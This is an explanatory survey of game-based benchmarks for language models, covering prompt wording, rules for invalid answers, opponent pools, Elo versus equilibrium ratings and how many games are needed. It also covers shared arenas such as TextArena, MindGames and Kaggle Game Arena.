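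| DeepSeek-7B | 7 → 90 | 52 → 3 | 4 → 48 | 36 → 37 |

Without the hints, the rate of illegal moves rose by 59.5 percentage points on average and the win rate fell by 38.3 points. The win rates are a poor measure of skill because each model played itself. They fell mainly where illegal moves became common, except for GPT-4 in Tic-Tac-Toe.

The hints also changed which models looked reliable. With them, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the most illegal moves in Tic-Tac-Toe. Without them, only GPT-4 had fewer.

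Chen and colleagues think that models have trouble with the vertical dimension of a board. A model reads the board as a string of text, so vertically adjacent squares are some distance apart in the string. This may be why results suffered more in Tic-Tac-Toe, where a move needs a row and a column, than in Connect-4, where it needs only a column.

### The same payoffs in a different story

The prompts in the examples so far changed how a model interpreted the game or its rules, but a story can also change which outcomes a model favors. Van Duijn and colleagues cite Lorè and Heydari's distinction between working out the best strategy from a game's structure and responding to its context, such as whether the other player is a diplomat or a casual friend.

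Cobben and colleagues found that most models defected when they saw only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers added the payoffs to the full stories, the share of equilibrium outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6. This drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, while GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly changed.

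The order of the options also affected results in Cobben and colleagues' coordination games, where two players succeed if they choose the same option without communicating. Models tended to choose the first option listed, so two copies of a model could match without reasoning about each other. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, the success rate fell by an average of 10.5 points from about 85%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points, so they probably relied more on the options' content.

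Other studies found similar effects:

- In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a story about sharing with friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business story, across three models and four games with identical payoffs. The estimate includes a deliberate 30% reduction to be cautious. However, it comes from rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new games.
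- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a test in which the same repeated games became a chief executive's financial decisions. The payoffs and earlier moves stayed the same, but the extra text made it harder for the smaller models to work out what kind of opponent they faced. The letters that labelled the actions also biased the models' choices.
- In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models played a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation often started lower and fell faster in Vietnamese. Each model had only six to ten runs per setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

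*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) concludes that a cooperation rate from a single set of payoffs could be a stable property of the model or a product of the prompt's wording and the size of the payoffs. Differences between wordings are sometimes as large as differences between models, so a ranking based on one prompt could mostly reflect how well each model suits that prompt.

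### Rules for invalid answers

Every harness needs a rule for replies that contain no legal move, and each rule distorts the results in its own way.

When a model's reply contains no usable move, GTBench discards the match and plays another. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games, asks the model once more. If the second reply also fails, it marks the round as failed and leaves it out of the statistics. Its software never guesses a move from keywords in the reply. Excluding failures keeps invented moves out of the data, but it favours a model that fails mainly in difficult positions, because the results then come mostly from easier ones.

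Token limits can matter a lot. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 201 of Claude's 1,500 replies reached the output limit. Of these, 200 were for unfamiliar positions, which was 40% of all its replies to such positions. The study counted a cut-off reply without a legal move as a failure, because the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format and Claude had started with free-form reasoning instead. This rule is defensible, but it means that Claude's score on unfamiliar positions partly measures how well it kept to the format.

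In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action. The researchers had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training for reasoning lost 71.9% of their games through such errors and only 2.8% by checkmate. Reasoning models lost 24.4% through errors and none by checkmate.

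A single score doesn't show how often a model wins or how often it loses through invalid answers. DeepSeek-R1 checkmated its opponent in 23.3% of games and lost 60% through invalid answers, while GPT-4o won 3.3%, lost 6.7% and drew the rest. Kolasani and colleagues calculate a score in which equal numbers of wins and losses give 50%. By that formula, GPT-4o gets about 48% and DeepSeek-R1 about 32%, although DeepSeek-R1 won seven times as often.

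Cobben and colleagues count an unreadable answer as incorrect, so a formatting mistake lowers a model's score just as a harmful choice does. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), in which groups of models revise their estimates over many turns, instead reuses a model's previous answer after repeated failures. The average rate of reused answers was at most 3.18% in any condition for one task, but one trial with Qwen reached 37.87%. When the software keeps reusing a model's answer, the model will look as if it is deliberately keeping its estimate.

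### Checks that would catch these faults

The simplest protection is to set a token limit high enough for models to finish their answers. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of models decide how much to contribute towards a shared target. If a reply reaches the token limit, the software asks again with a limit four times as large, up to 8,000 tokens. It never reads a move from a cut-off reply, since any number in it could come from unfinished reasoning. Across 187,000 decisions, no reply remained unreadable, and only two lacked the required final line.

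Pechon-Elkins and Chun now use a validity mask, which marks whether each recorded action matches what the model wrote. They exclude a model from a game's ratings if fewer than half of its moves are valid. The mask also helps compare versions of a model. Kimi K2.5 never returned an empty reply, so the earlier finding that its λ was lower than Kimi K2's was not evidence that it played worse.

They also published the transcripts of all 1,855 games with the masks, so other researchers can check both. Final scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because they don't distinguish default moves from real ones.

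A mask does not reveal a wrong equilibrium target or an unusual prompt. To catch these, researchers need to solve the game exactly as the software runs it and repeat the test with several prompt wordings.

Benchmarks can report invalid moves separately from the quality of play. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of browser video games, distinguishes replies with no usable command from commands that the game does not allow. GLM-4.6V's rates were 7.6% for the first kind and 0.7% for the second. The paper attributes the first kind largely to long reasoning that hit the token limit, the same cause as in Strategic Claim. Most of the strongest models tested had no invalid actions.

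A model with a low average failure rate can still fail often in particular situations. In LudoBench, Jain and Kumar found that Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in 4% of positions overall, but in 43% of those where a die roll would carry a piece past the finish.

Researchers could also enter a dummy player that always returns an empty reply. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first version, this player would have bid perfectly in the auction and could not have finished behind any opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

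## Opponents, score scales and numbers of games

A model's score depends on its opponents, how the results are turned into a number, and how many games it played. The suites differ in all three, so a score from one can't be converted into a score from another, even when both include a game of the same name.

### Undercover in MAgIC and LLMArena

In both suites' versions of Undercover, one player has a slightly different secret word from the others, and the players exchange clues and vote, but most other details differ.

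| | MAgIC | LLMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Players per game | 3 | 5 |
| Other players | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Tested model's role | Undercover in some games, civilians in others | Undercover only |
| Voting | One vote after two rounds of clues | A vote in each round, for up to two rounds |
| Games per model | 20 in each role | 100 |
| Undercover's expected score if everyone votes at random | 67% | 60% |

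The 67% comes from counting the possible votes. With three players voting at random, the undercover wins half the time and the vote is tied a quarter of the time. A win is worth 3 credits and a tie 2, so the expected share is (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2) / 3.

Chen and colleagues chose GPT-3.5-Turbo as the opponent because they thought other models would almost never beat GPT-4. This was sensible, since a fixed opponent separates models best when they win about half their games against it. By the Elo formula, if two models are 50 points apart and the weaker is level with the opponent, they win about 50% and 57% of their games. If the opponent is 380 points stronger than the weaker model, they win about 10% and 13%, and telling them apart takes about two and a half times as many games. GTBench's tree-search opponent beat every model at the board games so thoroughly that the results could not be used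 to rank the models.

Even against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the models in LLMArena won only 13 to 27 of their 100 games. Three of these models also appear in MAgIC, which has no separate results table for Undercover. Its nearest measure is Deception, which combines 20 games as the undercover with 20 as the chameleon.

| Model | MAgIC: Deception | LLMArena: wins as undercover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.5% | 25% |
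| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 27% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40.0% | 23% |

In MAgIC, Llama-2-70B is far behind the other two models, and the gap is too large to be luck. In LLMArena, it is only four wins behind GPT-4, a gap that two equal players would often produce. A rule for converting scores between the suites would have to turn 23% into 40% but 25% into 77.5%. The suites can disagree without either being wrong, because deceiving two copies of GPT-4 for one vote is a different task from surviving two votes among four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

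### One model, three rankings

Llama-2-70B ranks second of 14 models in LLMArena, fifth of six by Elo rating in GTBench and last of eight in MAgIC.

The three papers probably used the same model, Llama-2-70b-chat, which is tuned for conversation. Duan and colleagues name that version. Chen and colleagues write only "Llama-2-70B" in their main table but name the chat version in later ones. *MAgÏC* gives just "Llama-2-70B". Meta also released a base version without that tuning, but it would have been an odd choice for games that require answers in a fixed format.

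Much of the change in a model's rank between suites comes from which other models are ranked with it. All seven models in MAgIC are commercial, whereas 12 of the 14 in LLMArena are open and six have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Only three models appear in all three suites' rankings.

| Model | MAgIC: win rate | GTBench: average Elo | LLMArena: average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.3% | 1592 | 100.0 |
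| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.3% | 1514 | 88.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 26.5% | 1458 | 89.3 |

These three models rank almost the same across the suites. The only difference is that Llama-2-70B leads GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.6 points in LLMArena, and that lead disappears when the auction and Hanabi are excluded.

A bigger disagreement involves two DeepSeek models tested in both LLMArena and GTBench. Llama-2-70B is well ahead of them in LLMArena but behind them in GTBench.

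| Model | LLMArena: average score | LLMArena without the auction and Hanabi | GTBench: average NRA | GTBench: NRA in deterministic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 89.3 | 90.1 | -0.20 | -0.25 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 72.2 | 83.3 | -0.05 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.6 | 83.4 | -0.08 | -0.09 |

The choice of games explains part of this reversal. In LLMArena's auction, the DeepSeek models scored 20 and 15, while Llama-2-70B scored 94. Without the auction and Hanabi, Llama-2-70B's leads over them shrink from 17 and 28 points to about 7.

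**Opponents and prompts.** In GTBench, Llama-2-70B and DeepSeek-67B both averaged -0.17 in the probabilistic games, so the whole gap comes from the deterministic ones. Two of those four games, Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect-4, are also in LLMArena, where Llama-2-70B has the higher rating in both. Models played GPT-3.5-turbo in GTBench and each other in LLMArena. LLMArena's prompts show the board, whereas GTBench's prompts for these two games only list the moves. Either difference could have reversed the order of the two models, and the published results can't separate their effects.

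In GTBench, CodeLlama has a clear lead over Llama-2-70B on normalized relative advantage (NRA), but its lead on Elo is only 4 points. The two averages cover different games, because the Elo ratings include only five of the benchmark's ten.

**Chance.** Luck could account for several of the remaining differences:

- MAgIC's win rate averages seven roles with 20 or 21 games each. The 95% margin for the gap between two models is therefore up to about 12 points. Cohere, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 are all less than 8 points ahead of Llama-2-70B, so its true place could be anywhere from fifth to eighth.
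- GTBench's Elo ratings change after every match, so they never settle completely. The variance of such a rating levels off at about K / (8 × 0.00144), where K is the step size and 0.00144 is the change in the expected score per rating point. With GTBench's K of 20, a player of constant skill would still drift by about 42 points in either direction, or about 19 points averaged over five games. A 4-point gap between two averages means nothing.
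- Llama-2-70B's smaller loss to GPT-4 than to the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo may also be luck. The difference was 0.10 on NRA, and if all ten games were simple wins and losses, the 95% margin would be about 0.12.

Rankings of current models also depend on the test. In November 2026, Shadarevian and colleagues compared their card-game leaderboard with LMArena's ranking from human votes. The two had a rank correlation of 0.75 over eleven models, where 1 means identical order. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 did better in the games than in the votes, and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse. With only eleven models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

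### Three scores, three winners

Different scoring methods can rank the same models differently, even when the game and the number of hands stay the same. Suppose researchers test models A, B and C in a betting game against a fixed opponent, R.

- Against R, model A wins 70% of hands. It wins 1 chip each time and loses 3 when it loses.
- Model B wins 60% of hands against R and model C wins 55%. Each hand is worth 2 chips either way.
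- A and B win equally often against each other. C beats A in 70% of hands and B in 65%.

A pool rating is calculated from matches among a whole group of players. The ratings below come from fitting the Elo curve to all the results at once, with the same number of hands for every pair and the average rating set to 1500.

| Model | Hands won against R | Chips per 100 hands against R | Pool rating with R | Pool rating without R |
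|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **70%** | -20 | 1500 | 1452 |
| B | 60% | **+40** | 1491 | 1464 |
| C | 55% | +20 | **1572** | **1584** |

Model A ranks first by win rate, B by chips and C by pool rating. If R leaves the pool, B also moves ahead of A in the pool rating, although both models play as before. A's rating depended partly on how often it beat R, while B did slightly better than A against C.

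All three measures are valid. The win rate shows how often a model beats one particular player, the chip margin shows how much it gains from that player, and the pool rating shows how well it does against the whole group. Suites rarely publish enough results for readers to convert one measure into another.

### Why a rating depends on the pool

Ratings from different papers can't be compared directly because each paper uses its own starting value. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models duel over puzzles, gives a rating of 1000 to the model whose name comes first alphabetically.

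Rating gaps within one pool are meaningful, but they can change when the pool does. For example, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) recalculated the ratings for the bluffing game Strategic Claim after removing Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, whose recorded moves were mostly parser defaults. They report this in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, the corrected version of their benchmark paper.

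| Model | All seven players | Five remaining players | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1720 | 1562 | -158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1693 | 1517 | -176 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1656 | 1507 | -149 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1574 | 1426 | -148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1530 | 1488 | -42 |

The average rating in the pool is always 1500, so the other players' ratings fell when the two weakest left. This accounts for about 135 points of each drop. The rest comes from changes in the gaps between the remaining players. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 44 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash and is now 62 points ahead.

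If skill were a single number, removing players would change the gaps between the remaining ones only by chance. The gaps change systematically when some models are better than others at exploiting a particular opponent. In this example the opponent was a software fault, but a weak model with predictable habits would have the same effect. Ratings can also depend on the order in which the software processes matches. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found this in their first version, which updated ratings after each match. Their second version fits all the results together.

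Researchers could use a more complex rating model that allows for such matchups. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) compared Elo with such models on real games, many of which violated Elo's assumptions. Elo often predicted results better anyway, especially when each player had few games. The complex models did better when the data departed from Elo's assumptions and there were plenty of games. Most language model benchmarks have few games per player, so they would probably gain more from extra matches than from a more complex rating model.

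### How many games are enough

If a model wins a share p of n independent games, the 95% interval for its true win rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 21 games and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/21) = 0.109, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±21 percentage points. A model that won about half of its games could have a true win rate anywhere from about 29% to 71%. When two models play 21 games each, the margin for the difference between their win rates is about ±30 points.

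In MAgIC's cost-sharing scenario, Claude 2 and Cohere each reached agreement in 15 of 21 games and GPT-4 in 10, but two models equally likely to reach agreement would differ by at least five games by chance about one time in six. The 21 games also provide less information than 21 unrelated games would, because they are only seven variants, each played from three seats.

To see how many games would be enough, take the 50-point Elo gap, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57.2%. Researchers need to distinguish this from 50%, a difference of 0.072. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. If p̂ is the observed win rate, p is the true one and ε is the permitted error, then

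P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05:

1. 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ 0.05, so e^(−2nε²) ≤ 0.025.
2. Taking logarithms, 2nε² ≥ ln 40 ≈ 3.689.
3. Therefore n ≥ 3.689 / (2ε²).
4. With ε = 0.072, n ≥ 3.689 / 0.010368, or 356 games.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun give this figure. Without rounding the difference to 0.072, the answer is 362.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any true win rate. The usual normal approximation gives an interval of about ±7 percentage points with only 188 games. But at that number, a 50-point Elo gap would be statistically significant only about half the time. Researchers need around 380 games for an 80% chance of detecting it, so the 356 games from Hoeffding's inequality are a reasonable target.

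The required number of games grows quickly as the gap shrinks, from about 28 for a 200-point gap to about 95 for a 100-point gap. The table shows the same calculations for two-player matches in several suites.

| Suite | Games per pairing | 95% interval at a 50% win rate | Smallest detectable Elo gap (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMArena, rated games | about 4 | ±49 points | none |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | 10 to 18 | ±31 to ±23 points | about 450 to 260 |
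| Game Arena, chess | 40 | ±15 points | about 160 |
| GTBench | 50 | ±14 points | about 140 |
| Needed for a 50-point gap | 356 | ±5 points | 50 |

Winning all four games in a pairing is not enough to show that one model is stronger, because one of two equal players will do so about one time in eight. With 50 matches, GTBench would detect a true 50-point gap only about 13% of the time.

Suites make up for this by pooling results. Pechon-Elkins and Chun played more than 100 games per model across all pairings, and they say their statistical bound applies to the combined results, not to individual pairings. The ratings still had a median standard deviation of 40 points, too much to establish a 50-point gap between two models. Pooling also makes ratings depend on the pool of opponents again, because it combines results against different opponents by assuming that skill is a single number.

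Poker needs far more games because luck strongly affects the result of each hand. Suppose that result has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. After 3,800 hands, about the number each model played in an earlier online experiment called PokerBattle, the 95% margin of error is ±32 big blinds per 100 hands. It falls to ±14 after the 20,000 hands that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran per pairing, and to about ±5 after each model's total of 180,000 hands. The researchers reduced the effect of luck further by dealing each set of hands twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped.

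For simple games, the cost of running enough matches is manageable. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid model providers about $80 for 1,855 games. Playing 356 games for each combination of their 21 pairings of different models and five types of game would take about 37,000 games, which would cost around $1,600 at the same price per game. Using models that reason at length would cost considerably more, as would raising the token limit, which cut off many replies in the original experiment.

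## Shared arenas: TextArena, MindGames and Kaggle Game Arena

A shared arena is a platform where many models play under the same rules, prompts and scoring, and where new models can join later. This removes several of the differences that make scores from separate papers hard to compare. The three main arenas differ in which games they include, who may enter and how they turn results into a ranking.

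### TextArena

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of more than 57 text games, which had grown to 74 by publication. Of these, 16 are for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. The interface closely follows OpenAI Gym, a standard toolkit for training software by trial and error, so researchers can use the same games for training and testing.

An online server matches models with each other and with human visitors, and updates TrueSkill ratings after every match. By publication, 283 models had played, 64 of them hosted by the platform. All human players share a single rating, called "Humanity". It gives readers a human reference point, but it can change with the mix of visitors to the site.

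TextArena also scores each model on ten "soft skills", such as bluffing, persuasion and spatial thinking. The designers tag each game with up to five skills and give each tag a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag. If bluffing has a weight of 0.5 in a game where a model is rated 30, and 0.2 in a game where it is rated 20, the model's bluffing score is (0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.7, or about 27.

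One game can count towards several skills. Guess Who, in which the player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden character, has five tags, including theory of mind and memory recall, so a model that does well at it looks better at all five, regardless of which ones it used. The tags, like the ability labels in MAgIC and LLMArena, describe the skills that the designers expect a game to require.

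### MindGames: a competition with 944 entries

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 also used TextArena's software. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design and results. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents, each consisting of a model (usually a language model) and any prompts, code, memory or extra training the team added.

| Game | What the players do | Result of an invalid answer | Final-stage games with an error |
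|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto (2 players) | Secretly divide troops among three battlefields, over several rounds | Two in a row lose the game | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3 players) | Chat, then cooperate or defect with each opponent separately | The software plays "cooperate" | 0% |
| Codenames (2 teams of 2) | One teammate gives one-word clues, and the other picks the matching words on a board | An illegal clue loses the game | 38.6% |
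| Secret Mafia (6 players) | Hidden killers eliminate villagers by night, and everyone votes by day | Two in a row while voting eliminate the player; the software corrects other errors | 50.3% |

One track combined the first three games, and the other used only Secret Mafia. Each track had one division for open models with fewer than about 9 billion parameters and another without limits.

From July 7 to October 7, 2025, teams could test and revise their agents on an open ladder. The organisers kept some weak agents of their own online so that nobody had to wait for a match, and some entrants inflated their ratings by beating these agents repeatedly. For the final stage, from October 24 to November 10, the organisers reset the ratings, matched entrants mainly with each other, and required at least 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of every other game. The agent with the highest Codenames rating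 in the unlimited division did not qualify because it had played only one game.

The organisers released records of 29,571 games, including every observation and action. They used the records to check what the rankings measured, and found that many games ended because of errors, not strategy.

The team RLGaming won the small-model division of Secret Mafia. Its entry made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but another player made one in 129 of them. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. Wang, Thöni and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly shows which agents survived their opponents' mistakes. Only seven entries qualified in that division for a game with six seats, and one of them made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

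The organisers consider Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma the games with the most trustworthy rankings. This is reasonable for the top three small models in Colonel Blotto, which never lost a game through an error of their own. The ranking is less meaningful lower down. Team Corleone's fourth-placed entry won 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of its games ended when an opponent forfeited. If those count as wins, it won only two of the 112 games that players finished properly.

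The zero error rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an artefact of the software, which replaces every invalid answer with "cooperate", so it is no evidence that the ranking is sound. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's parser recorded "defect" instead, so the same invalid answer would make a model look more cooperative in the first benchmark than in the second.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* reanalyzes about 38,000 TextArena matches among 57 models, including matches with human players. It separately estimates how likely a match is to end early, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and which player is likely to win if it doesn't. The separate estimates show whether a model wins by playing well or by having fewer timeouts and invalid moves.

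### What the competition showed about training and prompting

The team In2AI won the three-game track in both divisions with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that it trained by trial and error on the competition's games. In the unlimited division, it finished ahead of agents that prompted GPT-5, and its final score was only slightly higher than the second-placed team's (38.0 against 37.1). GPT-5 had no special training for these games, so the result shows how well a small model can play known games after specialized training, but it is weak evidence about the model's strategic reasoning in general.

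In2AI submitted the same trained model to the small-model division, where its final score was 34.2. Different settings may explain part of the difference, but the model also faced different opponents, and a rating depends on the opponent pool even within one competition.

Several teams found that extra reasoning steps could hurt a model that had not learned to use them. When one team added a memory-and-deduction layer to its model, the model's win rate in Secret Mafia fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design had a 45% win rate.

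In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a small rule change from MAgIC's version affects what counts as good play. The player with the highest total still wins, but players choose separately for each opponent, so two of them can cooperate with each other while both defect against the third. This means a constant defector can lose, whereas it can't finish behind anyone in MAgIC's version. RLGaming reported that its trained agents had drifted into constant defection, which may be why its small-model entry won only 1.9% of its 257 games.

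The organisers froze seven of the best small-model entries, three for the first track and four for Secret Mafia, with their final ratings. A new agent plays 198 scheduled games against these fixed opponents, and only its own rating changes. This gives future papers a shared reference point without a live server. The margins of error are wide, however, with a 95% interval of about ±18 percentage points for the 30 games of Colonel Blotto.

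### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions, built Game Arena with Google DeepMind and a team at Google Cloud and opened it in August 2025 with a chess exhibition. According to Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the exhibition was a knockout, but the real ranking would come from more than a hundred matches between each pair of models. Werewolf and two-player poker followed in February 2026. In the tournaments that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe in the platform's technical report, each pair played 40 games of chess.

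Unlike MindGames, Game Arena tests models without tools or extra training, using each provider's default settings. A chess prompt gives the position in a standard notation and the moves so far, but not the legal moves. The only feedback on an illegal move is that it was illegal. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five retries per game, so their low ratings partly reflect difficulty keeping track of the board.

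The models all preferred the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, which raised the question of whether they were relying on memorized moves. The researchers ran a second version in which games began from 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed the same, except that the top two models, whose ratings were too close to separate, swapped places. This rules out dependence on a single opening but not on opening theory, since all 20 openings are probably in the models' training data.

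The poker prompt, written with advice from professional players, instructs the model to maximize its expected winnings and to play close to equilibrium but exploit an opponent's habits when it notices them. To help it notice them, each match lasts 100 hands, the model sees the full history, and both players' cards become visible after every hand. A second illegal action in a row counts as a check or a fold.

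Werewolf has eight players. The two werewolves know each other and kill a player each night. The other six are a seer, a doctor and four villagers with no special powers. Each night, the seer can learn one player's role and the doctor can protect one player. During the day, everyone debates and votes to expel a suspect. In 500 test games under standard rules, with Gemini 3 Pro playing every seat, the villagers' side won 73.4% of the time. Under those rules, the seer could reveal itself at once and the doctor could protect it every night. After four rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, the villagers' side won 56.7% of the time.

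These are the results for the models that were current in February 2026.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | -15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 5.5 | -0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | 29.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | -1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | -5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | -19.2 | -5.23% |
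| GPT-5 mini | 525 | -94.9 | -6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | -1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | -3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | -10.1 | not tested |

Gemini 3 Pro leads in chess and Werewolf but ranks eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 leads. When Google added Werewolf and poker, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini models led every ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* placed Gemini models first and second in Werewolf. The later technical report confirms the Werewolf result but not a Gemini lead in poker. Gemini 3 Pro played poker too cautiously, giving up its forced bet 43.8% of the time when the opponent raised, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2.

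The poker scores also depend on the weakest player. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, which raised its nine opponents' scores by about 10.5 on average. Grok 4 ranks third by winnings, although it won more than half of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, including 90% against GPT-5 mini.

### Why a copy can change an Elo ranking

The Werewolf column uses a different kind of rating, from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025). It addresses a weakness of Elo and of averages in general, which is that adding a copy of a player or a task can change the ranking even though no model plays differently.

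Suppose three models play Rock-Paper-Scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three are rated 1500. Now someone enters an identical copy of the scissors model. Rock now beats two of its three opponents, while paper loses to two. An Elo fit to these results puts rock at about 1592, paper at about 1408, and both scissors models at 1500. A company could raise the rating of one of its models in this way by entering several versions of another.

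Adding a copy of a model does not change equilibrium ratings. With one rock model, one paper model and two identical scissors models, the equilibrium probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are still one third each, and the two copies share the scissors third. Against this mixture, every model wins as often as it loses, so all four have the same rating.

Copied tasks cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues had 17 language models answer 500 prompts and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. They then added prompts on which the top model did badly, many of them duplicates. With 250 extra prompts, that model fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top model, and the researchers warn that a judge may favour its own answers. This doesn't affect the main finding, which is about how each ranking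 reacts to duplicates.

A ranking of chatbots for users should count duplicate questions, because when thousands of people ask the same question, the repetition shows what users want. In a game suite, the designers decide how often each situation appears, so repetition isn't evidence of what users need.

### The Werewolf rating step by step

Werewolf has built-in repetition, since four of its eight players are ordinary villagers. A plain average would mostly measure how well a model plays that role, and it would also favour models that happened to play more often on the stronger side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead calculate the rating from 31,472 games as follows:

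1. **Win rates by role.** They calculate how often each model's side wins when the model plays each role.
2. **An imaginary game.** Three players take part. One chooses a role and the other two each choose a model. If the first model wins 60% of its games as the seer and the second wins 50%, the first model player gets 0.10 and the second gets -0.10. The role player gets the size of the gap, 0.10, whichever model is ahead, so it prefers roles that separate the models.
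3. **An adjustment for luck.** They replace each gap with an estimate of the probability that the first model really has the higher win rate. The less certain the win rates are, the closer this is to one half, so the role player has less reason to choose a role with noisy results.
4. **An equilibrium.** They look for a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of a role and two models and tells each player only its own part, and no player can gain by choosing something else.
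5. **One equilibrium out of many.** A game can have many correlated equilibria. They take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible over roles and models.
6. **The rating.** A model's rating is its average result against opponents and roles drawn from this equilibrium. A rating near 0 means that it does about as well as the equilibrium's own mixture of models.

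The uncertainty estimate comes from repeating the calculation on random resamples of the games. The ranking uses a correlated equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium might settle on a single role, and the ranking would then depend on luck in that role.

The fifth step may bring the copying problem back. Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary entropy counts copies as separate options. With two options, the most even spread gives each a half, but if one of them has nine copies, the ten versions together get 10/11. They therefore invented affinity entropy, which treats near-identical options as one. In their experiment with extra prompts, rankings based on ordinary entropy were not protected from duplicates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not mention this correction, and if they used ordinary entropy, their rating protects less well against copies than the original method.

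Elo and two voting methods ranked the eight models in this pool in the same order, and the full results contained no loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The equilibrium rating separated the leading models more clearly and showed where they struggled. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost ground as the seer, who has to share secret information without drawing suspicion.

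### Ten games on one leaderboard

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) extended Game Arena to a ten-game suite with a combined ranking. The suite has five board games with no hidden information (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action), three two-player games with hidden information (poker, Dark Hex and bargaining) and two team games. It does not include Werewolf.

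Playing every pair equally often wastes matches on lopsided pairings, so a scheduler now decides how many games each pair needs. It fits ratings to the results so far and calculates its confidence that one model is stronger:

q = Φ(|d| / s)

Here d is the rating gap, s is the uncertainty of that gap, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in TrueSkill's formula. If the gap is twice its uncertainty, q is about 0.98. Once q passes 0.95, the scheduler starts to schedule fewer games, and it can add games again if q drops. This saved 61.7% of the planned games. Plomecka and colleagues point out that this figure overstates the savings in team games because it counts each one four times, but the savings across the other eight types of game were 61.9%.

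The method relies on Elo's assumption that skill is a single number. If a generally weaker model regularly beats one stronger model, the estimated overall ranking may still become certain enough that the scheduler cuts the matches that would reveal the exception.

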